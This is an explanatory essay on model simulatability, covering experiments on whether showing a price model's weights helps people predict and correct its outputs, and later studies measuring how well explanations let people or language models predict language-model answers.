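One model predicted an apartment's price from two features, adding $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot, then subtracting $260,000. The other also used the number of bedrooms, total rooms, days on the market, maintenance fee, and distances from the subway and a school. By the pencil-and-paper rule, the two-feature model takes 4 operations and the eight-feature model takes 16. Some participants saw the weights, while others saw only which features the model used and what it predicted. Everyone saw all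 eight features of each apartment. With one exception, the researchers used apartments for which both models gave the same prediction after rounding to the nearest $100,000, so any difference in people's behaviour had to come from how the researchers presented the model.

The first experiment had 1,250 participants, about a fifth of whom had no model. The others began with ten practice apartments and saw the model's prediction and the actual price for each. Then, for each of twelve new apartments, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and gave their own estimate of the price. The table shows the averages for the first ten new apartments, which were ordinary.

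| Features | Weights | Error in guessing the model's prediction | Distance between own estimate and the model's prediction | Error in own estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | shown | $132,000 | $155,000 | $233,000 |
| 8 | shown | $261,000 | $164,000 | $248,000 |
| 2 | hidden | $206,000 | $144,000 | $232,000 |
| 8 | hidden | $239,000 | $151,000 | $234,000 |

People who saw the weights of the two-feature model guessed its predictions significantly better than the others did. Seeing the weights of the eight-feature model did not help, and the people who saw them had the largest average error. In a later analysis, they did significantly worse than the other three groups combined. But those three groups include the one that did best, so this doesn't prove that hiding the eight weights would have improved people's guesses.

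Even $132,000 is a large error for a four-operation calculation. Someone who did the arithmetic would have been within $50,000 of the rounded prediction every time. Many participants must have estimated the result instead of calculating it, so the experiment tested a looser kind of simulation than Slack and colleagues did with their worksheets.

Participants stayed no closer to the predictions of the model that was easiest to simulate, although the researchers had expected them to. Estimates differed from the model's predictions by an average of $155,000 among people who saw the two-feature model with its weights, and by $151,000 among people who saw the eight-feature model with its weights hidden. The researchers had planned the experiment to detect a difference of $50,000 or more, so it could have missed a much smaller one. Participants would have done better to follow the model more closely,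 since its predictions for these apartments were more accurate than their estimates. People without a model did worse still, with an average error of $331,000.

### The apartment with three bathrooms

The last two apartments were unusual. One was a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms in 750 square feet, which had sold for $649,000. The two-feature model predicted $1.19 million and the eight-feature model $1.10 million. The researchers invented the other, which had one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. For this apartment, the two-feature model gives

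3 × $350,000 + 726 × $1,000 − $260,000 = $1,516,000

The apartment was invented, so it has no actual price, but the researchers were confident that the prediction was much too high. They seem to be right, since the bathrooms alone add more than a million dollars to the predicted price.

They had expected people who saw the weights to be better at correcting such mistakes. For the apartment with three bathrooms, people who saw the weights instead stayed significantly closer to the model's prediction. The average estimates in the four groups ranged from $1.25 million to $1.48 million. For the real apartment, the groups did not differ significantly in how far they moved away from the model's prediction, but people who saw the weights were significantly further from the actual price. People who had no model did better on this apartment than those who had one.

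In the second experiment, the researchers divided the prices by ten, in case New York's high prices had confused people. The 750 new participants behaved in much the same way. Their average errors in guessing the model's prediction were $12,000, $26,000, $20,000 and $22,000, in the order of the table. This time, the researchers predicted in advance that people who saw the weights would be worse at correcting the model's mistakes. Those people were worse at it for the apartment with three bathrooms, so the earlier result is unlikely to be due to chance.

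### When the effect disappeared

The third experiment had 1,000 participants, who estimated the prices of all twelve apartments before they saw a model. They then saw its predictions and could revise their estimates, but they never had to guess what it would predict. The researchers measured how far people moved towards the model using the weight of advice:

|final estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|

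Someone who starts at $800,000, sees a prediction of $1 million and settles on $900,000 has moved halfway to the prediction, so their weight of advice is 0.5. The average was 0.64 for people who saw the two-feature model's weights and 0.60 for people who used the eight-feature model with its weights hidden, but the difference was not significant. On the unusual apartments, people who saw the weights were this time no worse than the others at correcting the model.

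Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest two reasons for the change. One is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has already seen. In the first two experiments, people could see their guess of the model's prediction while giving their own estimate. Those who could simulate the two-feature model would have guessed near $1.5 million. Those who couldn't see the weights apparently assumed the model would allow for the odd layout, and guessed lower. In the third experiment, people saw their own first estimate instead.

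The other reason is information overload. The weights gave people more to look at, so they may have overlooked the odd combination of bathrooms and floor area. In the third experiment, they had already considered every apartment once before the weights appeared.

If anchoring was part of the cause, simulating the model well did some of the harm, because a person who simulates it perfectly writes down its mistaken prediction. A small side experiment suggests that people can also absorb a model's way of pricing. Participants gave a first estimate for each apartment before seeing the model. After seeing the two-feature model's weights, participants made first estimates for later apartments that were closer to its predictions, even though they had not yet seen those predictions.

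The fourth experiment tested these explanations on 800 people, using only the two-feature model. Participants did not have to guess its predictions, which removed that source of anchoring. Half saw a message flagging unusual apartments as possible outliers. The researchers reused the 726-square-foot apartment and invented another with three bathrooms in 350 square feet. The table gives participants' average estimates.

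| Apartment | Model's prediction | Weights shown | Weights hidden | Weights shown, with message | Weights hidden, with message |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 726 square feet | $1.52 million | $1.43 million | $1.32 million | $1.27 million | $1.27 million |
| 350 square feet | $1.14 million | $1.03 million | $0.92 million | $0.89 million | $0.84 million |

As before, people who saw the weights stayed significantly closer to the model's predictions for both apartments than people who didn't, when there was no message. With the message, both groups moved further from the model's predictions, and the difference between the groups was no longer significant.

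Anchoring on a guess can't explain the gap in this experiment, so overload is the better of the two explanations here. But the experiment did not track what people looked at, and two weights and a constant are not much to take in. Perhaps seeing how the model calculated a price made the price look justified, until the message gave people a reason to doubt it. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these possibilities.

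### Checking a calculation and doubting its result

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found the models' flaw by reading the weights. Each extra bathroom added $350,000 to the predicted price, however small the apartment was, and they designed the three-bathroom apartments to exploit this. Some participants saw the same weights, but they were pricing one apartment at a time, while the researchers were looking for weaknesses in the model as a whole. To find the flaw, a person has to ask how the prediction would change if an apartment gained a bathroom and nothing else changed. Susan can't necessarily answer that kind of question.

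Someone who calculates $1,516,000 for the apartment with three bathrooms has shown that the computer did the sum correctly. This helps someone like the defence lawyer, who may suspect that the computer got a client's score wrong. But to notice that the price is absurd, a person must also compare it with what they know about apartments. In these experiments, people were no more likely to do so when the model was easy to simulate.

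The results may not apply to everyone who uses a model. The participants were members of the public in a short online task, and an estate agent would probably have noticed the number of bathrooms. Participants also didn't have to write out the calculation. Someone who writes "3 × $350,000 = $1,050,000" may notice a weight they would have missed on a screen.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that designers ask people for their own estimate before showing them a model, and hide its weights until someone asks for them. Their third experiment offers some support for the first suggestion, but they did not test the second.

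## What does simulatability mean for models too large to run by hand?

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, a typical model uses nearly all of its parameters once as weights, and each weight takes one multiplication and one addition, as in a logistic regression. A model with 7 billion parameters, which is small by today's standards, therefore needs about 14 billion operations per token. A person doing one operation per second without stopping would take about 440 years to produce one token and about 44,000 years to produce a 100-token answer.

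A model too large to run by hand is not simulatable in Lipton's sense under any plausible reading of "reasonable time". Researchers still publish simulatability scores for language models, but these scores measure how well a simulator (a person or another language model) predicts the model's output with the help of an explanation, without doing any of the model's arithmetic. This newer sense, predictive simulatability, grew out of the simulation tasks that Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed, in which a person could work from an explanation instead of the model itself.

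### Measuring what an explanation adds

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, called a model simulatable if people can predict its output on new inputs, and dropped the requirement that they step through the calculation. They explained neural networks that judged whether a film review was positive and whether a person in census data earned more than $50,000 a year. These networks are tiny compared with a language model, but the census network has two hidden layers of 50 neurons, and the 2,500 multiplications between those layers alone would take a person about seven hours at ten seconds each.

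One of the five tested explanation methods, LIME, runs the network on many altered versions of an input and fits a small weighted sum to the outputs. For the review "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two", which the network classified as positive, LIME gave positive weights to "funny" and "moment" and a weight of −0.23 to "sucks". Participants had to predict the network's classification of a version with "bothers" instead of "sucks" and a few other changes. The words with positive weights were still there, which suggested that the classification would stay positive, and it did. Participants gave five correct answers out of six after seeing an explanation from LIME or one other method, compared with three out of six before seeing one.

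That was a what-if task. In the other test, participants studied 16 inputs with the network's outputs, then predicted its outputs for new inputs. They then studied the same 16 inputs again, this time with explanations, and repeated their predictions. The new inputs never came with explanations, because explanations often give away the output. The network was wrong on half of the inputs, so a participant who always gave the true answer would predict the network's output correctly only half the time.

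The 32 undergraduates gave 2,166 answers. Before seeing explanations, they answered correctly about 63% of the time on reviews and 71% on census data. Only two methods clearly helped. LIME raised accuracy on census data by 11 percentage points, and a method that compares each input with a similar stored example raised accuracy on what-if tasks by 9.5 points.

Even these gains are uncertain. Their p-values are 0.014 and 0.032, which a Bonferroni correction for the study's 20 comparisons would raise to 0.28 and 0.64. Participants saw explanations only on their second attempt at the same inputs, so practice may also have helped. The study gives better evidence against judging explanations by how much people like them, because participants' ratings did not predict whether they would answer correctly.

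### Explanations that a model writes about itself

In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) tested whether language models' explanations of their own answers let people predict their answers to altered questions. Suppose a model answers "yes" to "Can eagles fly?" and explains that all birds can fly. A reader will expect it to also answer "yes" to "Can penguins fly?" If it answers "no", the explanation has misled the reader, even though that answer is correct.

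Chen and colleagues measured the precision of an explanation:

precision = (1 / |C*|) Σ 1[h(x′) = o(x′)]

C* is the set of altered questions to which the explanation implies an answer, and |C*| is the number of questions in it. For each question x′, h(x′) is the answer a person infers from the explanation and o(x′) is the model's actual answer. The bracket equals 1 if the two answers match and 0 if they don't. If an explanation implies answers to eight questions and the model's actual answers match six of them, the precision is 6/8, or 0.75.

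GPT-4's explanations had a precision of 81% to 84% on yes-or-no questions that require general knowledge. In one failure, GPT-4 said a bacon sandwich was hard to get in Casablanca because people in Morocco rarely eat pork, but then said pork belly was not hard to find there. Precision was almost uncorrelated (0.012) with how plausible people found an explanation, which fits Hase and Bansal's finding about ratings.

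It is hard to tell how much the explanations contributed to the 81% to 84%. GPT-4 answers many such questions correctly, so a person who knows the right answer can often predict GPT-4's answer without an explanation. Comparing predictions made with and without explanations would account for this baseline, but the formula doesn't. The formula also leaves out questions to which the explanation implies no answer, so an explanation that covers little can still score well. Chen and colleagues therefore separately measured how varied the covered questions were.

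### Language models as simulators

GPT-4 agreed with people's inferences on the same yes-or-no questions about as well as people agreed with each other, which suggested that language models could replace people as simulators. They also cost less. In *ConSim*, Poché, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) tested 24,560 combinations of settings with GPT-4o-mini for about $7, whereas Slack and colleagues spent $3,500 on participants.

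ConSim tests explanations of text classifiers, such as a model that identifies a person's profession from a short biography. The explanations consist of concepts found inside the classifier, each shown as a few typical words. A test has three phases:

1. In the initial phase, the simulator receives a description of the task and, in some versions, a list of the concepts that matter most for each profession.
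2. In the learning phase, it sees example biographies with the classifier's outputs and, in some versions, the concepts behind each output.
3. In the evaluation phase, it predicts the classifier's outputs for new biographies, without explanations.

The score is the share of these predictions that match the classifier's outputs. Three language models gave similar rankings of the explanation methods, but the researchers acknowledge there is no proof people would rank them the same way. A language model used in place of people is a proxy, like the operation count, and needs to be checked against people.

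Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, asked 28 people to predict GPT-4's answers to altered yes-or-no questions, before and after reading its explanations. Accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, or 14 more correct answers out of 700, which may be due to chance. The explanations had a larger effect on confidence, which rose on average from 3.2 to 4.4 on a five-point scale.

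Two language models that acted as simulators in the wider study improved far more, by about 15 and 30 percentage points on average. They could apparently decline to guess, so part of this gain may come from answering more often. The language model was a poor substitute for people in this test. On the questions that people had also answered, it gave the same answer as the person only about 60% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

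### Simulators that solve the task themselves

A language model can also score well without using the explanation. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) repeated the ConSim tests with other simulators and more datasets, and added explanations that scored the most important words and explanations that were written justifications. As in the original tests, the classifier was wrong on half of the texts, so a simulator that always gave the true label would score 0.5.

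In the simplest version, simulators received only the task description and class names, with no explanations or examples of the classifier's behavior. They still scored above 0.7 on several datasets. Matching every correct output would give only 0.5, so a score of 0.7 means a simulator also reproduced at least 40% of the classifier's errors. Presumably the simulators and the classifier made the same mistakes on ambiguous texts.

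Explanations raised the scores only slightly for three of the four simulators, and the fourth did not show this pattern. The content of the explanations seemed to matter little. When the classes were dentist, physician and surgeon, one method's main concept for "dentist" consisted of words like "Scholarship" and "Professor", and another's of words like "Dentistry" and "teeth", but the average score was 0.712 with both methods. The gains were clearest on texts labelled with easily confused emotions, such as anger and annoyance, where simulators had more trouble finding the answer without an explanation.

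Instructing the simulator to reproduce the classifier's output, even when it would disagree, generally lowered the scores. This is a concern for training methods that use similar scores. *Self-CTRL*, a 2026 paper on training language models to explain themselves, proposes rewarding explanations that help a simulator predict the model's behaviour. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) includes a prompt warning the simulator that predicting the correct answer will not work, but such a warning may not be enough, at least for small simulators.

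ConSim uses a stronger remedy and hides the class names. It replaces "surgeon" with "Class_0", for example, and the simulator has to work out what Class_0 means from the examples and explanations. To test this remedy, Poché and colleagues invented an explanation method whose concepts are the class names themselves. When the classifier's output is Class_0, the explanation is "surgeon". This gives no information about how the classifier recognises surgeons, but the method beat every real concept method because it leaked the hidden labels.

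The researchers make five recommendations:

- Include extra cases in which the classifier is wrong. If these make up 80% of a test, a simulator that always gives the true label scores only 0.2.
- Include an explanation that only leaks the labels, as a baseline for the real methods.
- Use several simulators, preferably capable ones, and report the results for each.
- Repeat the test often enough for stable estimates, and report the size of each effect as well as its statistical significance.
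- Choose new or difficult tasks that the simulator can't easily solve from what it already knows.

The simulators had at most 15 billion parameters and did not reason before answering, so stronger ones might make better use of explanations. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, report more encouraging results for 18 language models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered a question, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explained its answer. Five other language models then predicted its answer for a case that differed in at most two details. The researchers measured how much of the possible improvement the explanation delivered:

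normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For example, an increase from 70% to 80% is a third of the possible 30-point gain. The normalised gain ranged from 11% to 37%, depending on which model wrote the explanations. But between 5% and 15% of explanations led all five simulators to the wrong answer.

Mayne and colleagues also replaced a model's explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer, which preserved roughly nine-tenths of the gain. The remaining tenth suggests that models have some information about themselves that others can't infer from their answers, but most of the benefit came from information another model could supply.

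### Highlighted sentences and written reasons

*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, a June 2026 paper by Hong and Roth, compares two sources of explanation for language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, about the size of the model in the 440-year estimate. Feature attributions identify the parts of a text that most influenced an answer, based on how the answer changes when those parts are altered. Self-written rationales are reasons the model writes for its answer, either while working towards it or afterwards.

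Each model answered a question about a passage. GPT-5-mini, acting as the simulator, then predicted the model's answer to another question about the same passage, with and without the explanation. The table shows the change, in percentage points, in the share of predictions that were exactly correct over 1,204 pairs of questions.

| Explanation | Llama | Mistral | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning before the answer | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |
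| Most influential sentence | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| Most influential sentence and words | 8.9 | 8.1 | 8.8 |
| Reasons written after the answer | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| Attribution rewritten in fluent prose | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| Most influential words | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |

Neither source was consistently better. Step-by-step reasoning helped most, but a single highlighted sentence helped far more than reasons written afterwards. Fluent prose helped little. Individual words probably gave the simulator too little context.

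The large gain from step-by-step reasoning seems to come mostly from what the reasoning reveals about the passage, so it doesn't mean that the simulator learned how a particular model thinks. Llama's reasoning improved predictions of Llama's own answers by 24.0 points, but it also improved predictions of the other two models' answers by an average of 18.2. In one example, the new question was when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded. The reasoning included the observation that the passage mentioned only an Office of Western Medicine, which practically answers the new question.

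Explanations based on a model's internal activity have not solved the problem either. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, collected unexpected behaviour from language models and tested what caused it. For example, Gemma misstated the range of a function called randomNum in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed its parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". Another language model, the simulator, had to predict whether such changes would alter the behaviour. Three tools that describe a model's internal activity in words did not improve the simulator's predictions, even when the researchers used strong simulators from three companies. The descriptions usually mentioned both the changed detail and the behaviour, but almost never a causal link between them.

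### What the two senses share and where they part

Both senses of simulatability are tested by comparing a simulator's answer with the model's actual output, but a match does not prove understanding in either case. A person may have filled in a worksheet mechanically, and a language model used as the simulator may have solved the task itself.

However, someone who has all the weights can only get the model's output wrong by making a mistake, whereas someone who correctly applies the explanation "all birds can fly" may still be wrong about penguins. Predictive simulatability therefore measures the explanation, and the same model can get very different scores with different explanations, as it does in the table. Chen and colleagues describe raw weights as a perfectly faithful explanation that is hardly simulatable, because people can't easily interpret them. But the weights of a small logistic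 regression are what make it simulatable in Lipton's sense.

The newer test needs only a model's outputs and an explanation, so researchers can apply it to a model whose owner keeps the weights secret. It would be less useful to the lawyer with a client's risk score, because predicting the score from an explanation does not verify that the company calculated it correctly. For what-if questions, Karvonen and colleagues point out that predicting the effect of a change is not useful in itself when one can make the change and run the model.

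Predictive simulatability also has no operation count, because the simulator has no fixed list of steps and may reason, remember or guess. One could instead count the steps needed to apply an explanation. A LIME explanation with five weights and a constant takes at most five additions and a comparison, but this low count doesn't show that the explanation is right. For one film review in Hase and Bansal's study, LIME gave a constant of 0.91 and five weights smaller than 0.04, so the total would stay above 0.7 whichever of the weighted words changed. But the network's prediction switched from positive to negative after a few words in the review changed.
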